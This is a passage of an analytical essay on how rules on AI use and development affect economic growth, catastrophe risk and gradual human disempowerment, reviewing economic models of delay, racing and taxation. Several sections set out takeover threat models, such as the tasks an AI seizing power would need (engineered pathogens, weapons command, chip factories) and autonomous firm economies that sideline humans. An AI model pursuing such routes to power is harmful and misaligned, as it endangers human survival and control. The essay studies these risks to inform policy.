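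The high labour share matters for gradual disempowerment because people whose work is scarce and well paid have bargaining power. But the model assumes that humans actually do the closed tasks. If a doctor merely signs what an AI system has written, a human does the task only in the legal sense. Output also rises, because a doctor who only signs can see more patients. If AI lets people do twice as much in the closed tasks, the ceiling in the example doubles from 5 to 10.

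The ceiling also rises if workers whom AI has replaced can move into the closed tasks. The simple formula assumes that everyone stays where they were, but Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows these moves and gives a ceiling of 25 instead of 5. At *m* = 100, output would be about 13 times the original, with 71 percent of the workforce in closed tasks. So a licensing system that also limits how many people may enter the profession holds back growth much more than one that only keeps out AI.

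It is hard to say how much such rules would matter in practice, because the result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. With 20 percent of tasks closed and nobody changing jobs, the ceiling would be anywhere from just under 4 times to almost 50,000 times the original output. The estimates also come from an economy in which machines and workers divide the work in familiar ways, so they may not be a good guide to how well people could manage without, say, human judges.

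A ceiling limits how large the economy can get but not how quickly it gets there. At 30 percent growth a year, output rises fivefold in about six years. An economy capped at five times its current size could still have a short period of explosive growth if firms adopted AI that fast. Slow adoption would prevent this even if every task eventually opened to AI.

### Could regulation keep the tasks closed?

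Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, and regulation was among those they took most seriously. They still judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block such growth, which on their scale means a 10 to 33 percent probability. They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all human work. They reached these estimates by considered judgement rather than from a model.

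Rules could limit either the development of AI or its use. Governments could restrict large training runs, or courts could interpret copyright so broadly that developers lost access to much of their training data. Legislators could also bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a human supervised it, which would create closed tasks like those in the example.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such rules may delay AI's economic impact but doubt that the rules would last. AI that could replace most labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude and bring an overwhelming military advantage, so governments would have strong reasons to permit it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has worked imperfectly, rather than to the regulation of nuclear power. They also mention England's failure to stop the export of its industrial machinery.

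To block explosive growth, rules would have to hold for decades in nearly every large economy. If a country with 5 percent of world output opted out and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 2 percent, it would produce half of the world's output after about twelve years. Other countries might slow it down by refusing to sell it chips or energy, but they would have to keep that up as well.

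Enforcement would also become harder over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of progress in computer vision, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 or every 16 months. Over ten years, it would fall by a factor of about 10,000 or 180, and a legal limit on training computation would have to fall by the same factor to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers, since the human brain shows that human-level performance doesn't require a data centre.

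More recent evidence suggests that a limit could last longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work finding that better algorithms have mostly helped large models. At small scale, efficiency improved only about 1.5-fold a year, which compounds to less than 60-fold in ten years. If this pattern continues, people who train small models in secret will benefit less from published research than Erdil and Besiroglu feared.

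Their argument from incentives is also less clear-cut than it looks. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, opening the closed tasks would multiply output by 2.8 at *m* = 10 and by 21 at *m* = 100, so the pressure to repeal the rules would grow as AI improved. But by then, the people who do the closed work would receive most of the economy's income, giving them both the money and the motive to defend their licences. Many restrictions on Dourado's list have survived for decades despite their cost to the public, because the people who benefit are well organised. It is unclear whether organised resistance would still succeed against gains as large as those in the example, or against a government that feared military defeat.

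### Recent estimates of the bottlenecks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for slow growth, and its model is behind the forecast of 4 percent more output by 2040. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so automation raises growth by moving tasks from workers to machines. A summary of their work by Markus' Academy (2026), a Princeton webinar series, attributes about half of past growth to this process. But automation also spreads capital over more tasks and leaves the slowly improving tasks to humans, so productivity growth may slow even while machines take over more work.

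Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones's research, while accepting that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, but the post predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because automation could happen earlier than Jones considers. Even 13 percent would be several times the usual growth rate of a rich country, so this model does not by itself imply slow growth. Its results depend heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks, which we cannot determine from economic history.

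Cunningham and colleagues consider political and social barriers as well as technical ones. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion fell through over three years. These figures don't measure how much computing capacity the industry lost, since a company can build elsewhere. But they show that resistance can have an effect without the global coordination that Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind.

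The same paper considers whether AI research could speed itself up without more workers or computing power. On a rough calculation, research productivity would have to rise by 15 percent for each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. So far it seems to have risen by at most about 9 percent per point. That estimate relies on a survey of Anthropic's own engineers that probably overstates the benefit, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the true figure has been rising.

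### What a ceiling on output leaves open

These growth models measure total output, and a takeover might not need much of it. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and *m* = 100, total output is only 4.8 times the original, but the output of every open task is 100 times the original. If chip-making and drone assembly were entirely open to AI, there could be 100 times as many chips and drones even though the economy had grown less than fivefold. The products of the open tasks would have become so cheap that they accounted for only 4 percent of spending, so measuring AI's importance by its share of GDP would make it appear to be shrinking.

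Erdil and Besiroglu argue that customers who insist on human service might hold down GDP, but military strength, energy use and chip production could still grow explosively. The same is true of legal restrictions. Coey (2025) similarly argues that broad sectors of the economy could change radically even if overall growth stagnates.

The models even allow for superintelligence without much growth. Aghion and colleagues describe an AI system that improves its own performance on cognitive tasks until its intelligence explodes. The effect on output may be modest if physical tasks are essential and the system cannot find ways to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help with AI research from those useful in the wider economy. In their model, AI research can accelerate even if the wider abilities do not, because only the research abilities feed back into better algorithms.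 A use rule would weaken a different feedback loop, in which revenue from AI products pays for more chips. Currently, though, investors fund most of the laboratories' spending because they expect future revenue.

A Markus' Academy summary of Jones and Tonetti's work gives the delay to explosive growth as about 75 years, but dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". If every link in a chain is necessary, breaking one does great damage. For example, an AI system that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

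The economies in which closed tasks most hold back AI-driven growth are also the easiest to cripple. Suppose an attack cuts the output of tasks with a 20 percent weight to a tenth of its normal level. Under the formula, total output falls by 25 percent with an elasticity of 2, and by 64 percent with an elasticity of 0.5.

By the critical-path test, a closed task delays a takeover only if the takeover needs that task. Teaching, therapy, court judgments and most medical care make up a large part of a rich economy, but an AI system does not need permission to do any of them in order to seize power. Other tasks are more likely to be necessary:

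- choosing and approving experiments in AI research, if the system has to improve itself first
- laboratory work with pathogens, if it plans to use an engineered disease
- command of weapons, if it plans to use existing armed forces
- building and repairing chip factories and power stations, if it needs more computing power than it can steal or has to survive without human help

Some of these tasks contribute very little to GDP. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons has no visible effect on growth, and requiring a person to approve every large training run wouldn't either. In a growth model, a task closed to AI by law is the same as one closed by a physical obstacle, because firms are assumed to obey the law. But a locked door or the lack of a robot hinders a system willing to break the law much more than a licence requirement does.

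## Models of delay: when slowing AI lowers the total risk

A delay lowers *p*, the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens, only if people put the extra time to use. They might do safety research, find out which uses of AI are harmful, or build institutions that can respond.

The value of extra time for safety research depends on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that a short delay provides a lot of protection if the research is productive, but the same protection could take years if it is not very productive.

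### Risk per step and risk per year

Training a stronger AI model could be dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Economists call this *step risk* or *transition risk*. It is like crossing a minefield, where each step is risky but standing still is not. A model could also be dangerous once it is in use, since every month gives it new chances to act against its developers' intentions. They call this *state risk*, and it continues over time, like the risk of living below a weak dam.

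Slower progress involves the same number of steps but adds months of exposure to state risk. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, it therefore increases state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A complete pause postpones the next step, but existing models remain as dangerous as they were unless safety research continues.

### A two-year delay in numbers

Suppose that reaching a dangerous level of capability carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each added year of safety work beforehand cuts the risk by a tenth. One year of delay would reduce it to 18 percent, and two years to 16.2 percent.

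But chip factories keep running during the delay. When development resumes, the laboratory has far more computing power than it would have had without the delay, so it may jump to the dangerous level more abruptly. If this makes the jump 15 percent more dangerous, the risk rises to 16.2 × 1.15 = 18.6 percent. The existing models might also carry a state risk of, say, 1 percent a year during the delay.

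| Two-year delay with | Total risk |
|---|---|
| nothing useful happening | 20% |
| safety work | 16.2% |
| safety work and stockpiled chips | 18.6% |
| safety work and 1% yearly state risk | 17.9% |
| safety work, stockpiled chips and 1% yearly state risk | 20.2% |

In the last row, the delay does slightly more harm than good. Even without the chips, waiting forever would be a mistake. With a state risk of 1 percent a year, the total risk falls to 15.7 percent after eight years and then starts to rise, because each further year of safety work removes less risk than the waiting adds.

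A use rule leaves the risk at 20 percent, unless it costs developers so much revenue that they train their models more slowly.

The example assumes that safety work is productive enough to matter, and Gan asks how productive it would have to be. In his scenario, which borrows its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75 percent. A regulator promises to keep the risk at about 1 percent a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year.

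Without protection, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the first promise allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the laboratory's computing power goes to safety, so the research needs about 17 of the 30 months that the second promise allows. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises. These figures come from judgements about an imagined case and are not estimates of the real risk, but they show how a plan for delay can fail even when everyone obeys it.

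### Four formal models

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending human existence. How long society should run it depends on the value of a year of life, which in the United States is about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Society should run the AI until that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. The multiple rises as people get richer and value their lives more relative to further consumption, so society should eventually stop.

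That point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. If it declines slowly (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it declines somewhat faster, society should stop after 4.5 years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 percent a year, the ratio is only 5. Since a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, society should never switch it on. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up", but they show how much the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows.

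In this model, stopping is perfectly safe and no one does safety research. It can therefore show how far to develop AI, but it gives no reason to reach that point slowly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that is already dangerous. Suppose humanity faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until better technology makes it safe. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is 18 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes 10 years and the total risk is under 10 percent. Stopping technological progress would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

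Technology could also reduce risk by making people richer. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs what they produce, whereas a rich one can afford to give up some consumption for safety. Under good policy, the yearly risk first rises and then falls. In one simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival from today, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. For step risk, however, faster progress can raise the total, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether doing many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

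This result applies when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve only as time passes. Speeding up the dangerous technology alone can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. A race to build more capable models looks more like the counterexample than like balanced progress, unless those models speed up safety research and lawmaking just as much. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, progress reduces risk partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, so they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies.

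Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is about adoption. According to Jones's summary of an earlier version, delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are partly irreversible. In an invented example, a new system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10 a year, and a 30 percent chance of being harmful and causing a loss of 15 a year. The system could be used over the next ten years, and everyone will know after the first year whether it is safe. Adopting it now, with no way to abandon it later, has an expected value of 25. Waiting a year and adopting it only if it is safe has an expected value of 63. If people could abandon the system as soon as they knew it was harmful, adopting it now would be worth 65.5, and there would be no reason to wait.

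The example assumes that people learn about the harm just by waiting. Some harms become visible only when people use a technology, so delaying its use teaches nobody about them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption, citing work by the economist Joshua Gans.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success, and it may know more than the regulator. In each period, the regulator caps the firm at the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. It adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, and the firm can scale up more slowly than the cap allows.

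If the firm goes more slowly, it must have a reason for caution. A reason that persuades a firm more willing than society to take risks would persuade society too, so the regulator loses nothing by letting the firm decide. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

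But this adaptive speed limit could be high. Koh and Sanguanmoo regard the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" as premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot. They also leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it, and their model includes only one firm, with no rivals.

### Why the models disagree

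The four models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens while people wait.

| Model | Source of danger | Effect of waiting | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | running a powerful AI | none | stop at some point, at any speed |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner (main model) | living with existing technology | more years in danger | speed up all technology together |
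| Acemoglu and Lensman | adoption that people cannot fully undo | knowledge of the harms | adopt gradually |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | scaling up that nobody can undo | knowledge, perhaps also protection | cap the speed and adjust the cap |

Jones also weighs survival against consumption, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results are about the chance of survival alone.

For AI, the disagreement largely depends on how dangerous the world would be without further progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation puts today's risk at about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a two-year delay would add 0.2 percentage points of risk, while the safety work in the earlier example removes 3.8. So someone could accept their argument about technology in general and still want to delay advanced AI, provided the next steps are much more dangerous than standing still and safety research works. If existing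 AI systems were very dangerous and only better ones could defend against them, the argument for speed would be much stronger.

Limiting the speed of training can delay the arrival of a dangerous model. The arguments for delay support rules on AI use mainly where the harm comes from adoption, as it might with gradual disempowerment.

### From lost sales to slower training

Rules on AI use could still slow development by cutting the sales that pay for training. Developers with less money would train more slowly. Each step is plausible, but the effect can shrink at every one.

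Suppose a developer would earn 30 percent of its revenue in regulated industries, and rules on AI use halve those sales. Its revenue falls by 15 percent. If sales pay for 40 percent of its research computing and investors pay for the rest, the computing budget falls by 6 percent. Gan assumes in his baseline that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research slows by about 3 percent. A project that would have taken 18 months takes about 17 days longer. Even if sales paid for all the research computing, the delay would be only about a month and a half.

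Lost customers may also be easy to replace. Gan cites a statement by the AI developer Anthropic that demand for computing power has historically exceeded its capacity. If hospitals don't buy computing power from a company in that position, the company can sell it to software firms, though perhaps at a lower price.

Sales and training seem only loosely linked at present. According to Gan, one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. Customers would have to pay at least 3.7 times the cost of the computing they use to cover the laboratory's total computing bill, before any salaries. If they pay less, investors have to make up the difference.

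Those investors are paying for expected future sales, which makes the effect of a use rule harder to predict. A rule that blocked many sales today would hardly matter to them if they expected legislators to repeal it in three years. But if they expected a rule to last for decades in every rich country, they could reduce funding immediately, before the developer lost any customers.

In the short run, a use rule might even speed up development. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it can divide between customers and research. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research and 45 percent for customers. If a use rule cut customer demand by a fifth and the laboratory moved the idle chips to capability research, that research would go about 9 percent faster. The speedup is unlikely to last if the lost revenue leads the laboratory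 to buy fewer chips the following year.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a shortage of capital or electricity, or slow growth in the wider economy, may eventually hold back the expansion of computing power. Developers would then depend more on revenue from customers and on the data that wider use generates, so rules restricting use could slow development more. On present evidence, these rules probably delay development by weeks rather than years, but the delay might be longer if investors lost patience.

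### Stockpiled chips

Critics of pauses often say that chips will accumulate and cause a sudden leap when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that pauses for a year restarts with four times as much and can do research twice as fast.

This is a serious problem if fast steps are more dangerous than slow ones, which is the assumption behind the 15 percent in the earlier example. Gan assumes instead that a step's danger depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly. If so, the extra chips do harm mainly by leaving less time for safety research between models.

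Pauses could also do some good. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the other three eighths for safety. In Gan's scenario, policies of this kind can reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. But a laboratory with competitors has little reason to restart this way unless a rule requires it, so a pause needs rules for how it ends.

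One advantage of a delay caused by lost revenue is that a developer that cannot afford chips cannot stockpile them, although someone else might buy them.

### Less careful rivals

A country that slows its own laboratories may lose its lead to a country that takes fewer precautions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because at first about four fifths of its progress comes from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes, so its progress slows.

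In this model, some rules meant to reduce risk increase it. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it raises the overall chance of one because it slows the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up and has very capable but less safe systems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical factors.

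Gan finds that slowing down together can be in both countries' interest, as long as each can detect cheating in time to respond. But chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can catch up. After two years, catching up takes less than 6 months instead of 12. In his main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one side after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. A pause of several years would therefore need cheap monitoring or a limit on chips.

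Rules on where AI can be used largely avoid the problem of rivals catching up, since a country that keeps AI out of its courts, for example, doesn't give up much of its lead.

### Lost benefits

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it also means that some people will die who could have been saved. Jones finds that the chance to save these lives is the main reason a cautious society might accept a large existential risk. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but longer lives do not lose their value in the same way.

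About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, so that a two-year delay leads to 12 million more deaths. If the delay reduces the risk of extinction from 20 to 16.2 percent, it saves about 300 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, and future generations as well, so it is clearly worth it. But suppose instead that AI would prevent every death and that chips have been stockpiled. The delay then leads to 120 million more deaths, while it reduces the risk only to 18.6 percent and saves about 110 million people on average, so it is no longer worth it for people alive today.

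Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If nobody could eliminate that risk, the planner might even prefer to do without AI that outperforms humans at all economically valuable work. This conclusion fails only if people's happiness can grow without limit as they get richer.

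The comparison is worse for a rule that restricts the use of AI but not its development. If hospitals may not use an AI system that would have saved patients, those patients die and the risk from the laboratory is still 20 percent.

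## Scenarios in which humans lose control through the economy itself

Rules on the use of AI are more useful against gradual disempowerment, because the danger there is the spread of AI through the economy. A law that keeps humans in charge of lending, hiring and sentencing directly slows their loss of influence. But it works only as long as it stays in force, and firms and governments may have strong reasons to get rid of it.

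The loss of influence counts as existential only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss as permanent when people have no realistic way to regain their influence, even if they still hold elections and sit on company boards.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these institutions have always needed people to function. A government that ruins its population, for example, loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Since every society so far has depended on human work, nobody has seen how institutions behave when they don't need it.

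Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and most consumers get their money by working. If firms pay for AI instead of employees, people lose influence as workers and customers. Firms have good reasons to switch, since AI needs no sleep or minimum wage, and a company that insists on human approval may lose business to one that does not. The switch can start early because students and employers stop paying for training if they expect AI to take over a profession, which leaves human workers less skilled and makes AI more attractive. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that human productivity could collapse in this way, even in tasks where people would otherwise have kept an advantage.

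Governments need people to enforce their orders as well as to pay taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep them reasonably content. Obedient autonomous weapons would remove this check, and AI surveillance could let governments stop a protest before it began. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI system to understand their rights.

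Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can write and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive with few human believers. Human culture might still flourish in some ways. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to that of Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in those cultures have better tools and reach more people than before, but the cultures have little influence on the states around them.

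In the milder scenario, people are rich but decide very little. In the harsher one, AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues think the state would shift the problem rather than solve it if it protected people from the economy, for instance by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and they could no longer put pressure on it by withholding their work and taxes, which it would not need. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may read. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the state, but it would also increase the rewards for manipulating voters.

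Money can also weaken defences directly. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence laws and public attitudes. AI firms could do the same with much larger profits, and the laws they obtained would make them even richer.

The argument shows that several defences could fail together, but not that they must. A government that still answers to its voters can regulate an industry before the industry becomes rich enough to control the government, so it matters a great deal which happens first.

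### An economy of autonomous firms

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how such an economy might arise. Idealistic people set up companies that run without human managers, hoping to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Later, other autonomous companies supply these with raw materials from mining, oil drilling and forestry. At some point, a group of these companies can maintain and expand an economy without any humans. People then lose what Critch and Krueger call their "trade leverage", because they have nothing to offer that the companies need.

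The companies could make the planet uninhabitable for humans without being hostile to them. Humans can survive only within a narrow range of conditions, and companies in an economy that doesn't need humans have no commercial reason to limit pollution or resource use to preserve those conditions. No single developer has built the whole system, so nobody in particular is responsible for making it safe.

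Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later called this a "production web". In their account, companies automate to work faster, and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those also respond faster. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch estimated in 2024 that there was a 50 percent chance of humanity ceding control in some such way and dying out, on top of other risks. He thought most of this danger lay between 2030 and 2040. These are one researcher's judgements, and the dates seem early for an economy that can mine, build and repair everything it needs.

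The scenario also shows where people would keep their leverage longest. If automated firms can do everything except repair power lines, the people who repair power lines can still stop them. A use rule that reserves an essential task for humans could therefore preserve much more influence than its share of GDP suggests, as long as the firms obey it. (Whether AI systems would respect law and property is a separate question.)

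### The intelligence curse

Oil states provide some evidence of how governments behave when they do not need their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use them to predict what will happen once states earn most of their money from AI. When a government is funded by taxes on wages, it gains from good schools and courts because they make people more productive, whereas a government funded by oil can get by with the roads and ports it needs to sell the oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to create worse incentives than oil does, because oil states still need some workers and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

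Oil states have a mixed record, as *The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges by quoting the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position*, a paper about taxing AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), also uses the oil comparison, but it names Oman and Saudi Arabia among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

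Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt, which can push an autocrat into building a welfare state. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. If they are right, Norway is the better model, and countries need to decide who controls the revenue from AI before there is much of it.

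Under the intelligence curse, a small group of people who own the AI systems, rather than the systems themselves, might rule everyone else, at least for a while. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on whose influence matters. In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a co-author replied that the case for action also holds for "merely catastrophic risks".

### A tax base that moves from people to AI

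The United States is an example of how quickly a government's incentives might change. The federal government gets roughly half its revenue from individual income taxes and a third from payroll taxes. If two thirds of the income tax falls on pay, and the rest on investments and business profits, taxes on labour bring in about two thirds of federal revenue.

Suppose AI takes over so much work that half of these labour taxes disappear, and the US government replaces them with taxes on AI firms. Labour and AI firms would then each provide a third of its revenue, so the United States would depend on AI firms about as much as Norway depends on oil. *The Intelligence Curse* gives oil's share of state revenue as about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on all companies together provided 11.5 percent in 2022.

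Suppose a proposed law would raise AI firms' profits by 10 percent and lower everyone's pay by 5 percent, perhaps by abolishing a licensing rule. Before the change in the tax base, when AI firms paid hardly any tax, this law would have cut federal revenue by 3.3 percent. After the change, the government would lose 1.7 percent of its revenue through lower pay but gain 3.3 percent from AI firms, so its revenue would rise by about 1.7 percent. The finance ministry would then have a reason to support the law rather than oppose it, even though labour still provides as much revenue as AI does.

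Voters could still reject the law, and Norway's experience suggests that a sound democracy can withstand this degree of dependence. But Norway's employers and army still need its people, so the comparison may be too reassuring.

Even a government that wanted to go on living from taxes on labour might be unable to. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of GDP:

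(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when labour receives 60 percent of income, 26 percent when labour receives 30 percent, and under 10 percent when labour receives 10 percent. Most rich countries could not pay for their current public services with 26 percent of GDP, so they would have to tax something else.

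### Which rules would hold?

Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that limit AI's influence but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say. The table lists who would benefit from removing each kind of rule and how other countries could put pressure on it.

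| Rule | Who gains from removing it | Pressure from other states |
|---|---|---|
| Required human decisions | firms that pay people to check AI output; armies that want faster weapons | rivals that skip the checks produce and fight faster |
| Limits on ownership and voting by AI | investors in self-running companies; parties that expect AI systems' votes | companies register where no limits apply |
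| Taxes on AI | AI firms and their shareholders | firms move profits and data centres to low-tax countries |
| Public ownership of capital | private investors; politicians who want to spend the proceeds of a sale | countries that reinvest everything outgrow those that pay their citizens |
| Competition policy | the largest AI firms; security agencies that rely on them | governments protect their own firms against foreign rivals |

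The more a rule slows economic growth, the faster this pressure works. If two countries start with equally large economies and one keeps a rule that lowers its growth from 5 to 3 percent a year, its economy will be half the size of the other's after about 36 years. If the rule lowers growth from 10 to 3 percent, this takes less than 11 years. A rule that slows growth only slightly could therefore last for generations, unless a war or a crisis made even a small disadvantage seem unbearable.

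Competition between states has sometimes helped ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues note that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. But they also cite Morgan MacInnes and others, who studied how competition shapes states and concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Once AI systems are better workers and soldiers than humans, the same competition would reward states for spending less on their citizens.

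**Required human decisions** can become a formality, as when a doctor signs whatever an AI system has written. Legislators could limit the number of cases each person may approve, but this would make the rule more expensive and increase the pressure to repeal it. The rule is more likely to last where the decisions are few and important, such as going to war or amending a constitution.

**Limits on ownership** could require every AI system that does business to have a human owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes special corporations that have human owners and hold AI agents. An owner would have a reason to stop an agent from spending the company's money on its own goals. The paper also considers the objection that these corporations would hasten gradual disempowerment by letting AI control more of the economy. Part of its answer is that AI will become economically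 important anyway. Both points seem right, but an owner who understands nothing about the business may have little control over it. Owning wealth also doesn't guarantee power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

Denying AI systems the vote would barely reduce economic growth, so competition between states would put little pressure on them to weaken that rule. But the rule may not protect humans much. American corporations can already fund political activity, so an AI-run company could influence an election without voting.

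**Taxes on AI** raise money but make the government depend on AI firms, as in the example above. Irwin and colleagues favour a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the small units of text that language models process and that providers bill for. Countries would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so firms could not avoid it by moving their profits abroad, and countries without AI firms would also receive revenue. However, the tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, not to sales between businesses. This makes sense while people do most of the consuming, the stage Irwin and colleagues have in mind. In an economy of autonomous firms that trade mainly with each other, the tax would raise very little.

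**Public ownership** gives people an income that doesn't depend on their work. At a return of 3 percent, Norway's fund could pay each citizen about $9,000 a year. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further and propose treating AI as a commons. They argue that developing AI in an economy devoted to endless growth is an existential risk, since AI systems would learn to pursue growth at humanity's expense. But a country that gave up growth would be especially vulnerable to rivals that did not. Public ownership also protects people only as long as they control the government, because whoever controls the government controls the fund.

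Carvalho considers **competition policy** a critical tool. He fears that a few AI firms will absorb energy, logistics and much else, and could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. He expects governments to help these firms, because rivalry with other states and the need for growth would lead politicians to exempt AI from ordinary laws. Breaking up the firms would make it harder for a few people to seize power. But it would not restore the demand for human work, and it might speed up automation, since the production web arises from competition between firms.

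None of these rules would be enough on its own. Inexpensive rules that people adopt early seem most likely to survive, but expensive ones, such as keeping humans in most jobs, do more to preserve bargaining power.

### Conflict and backlash

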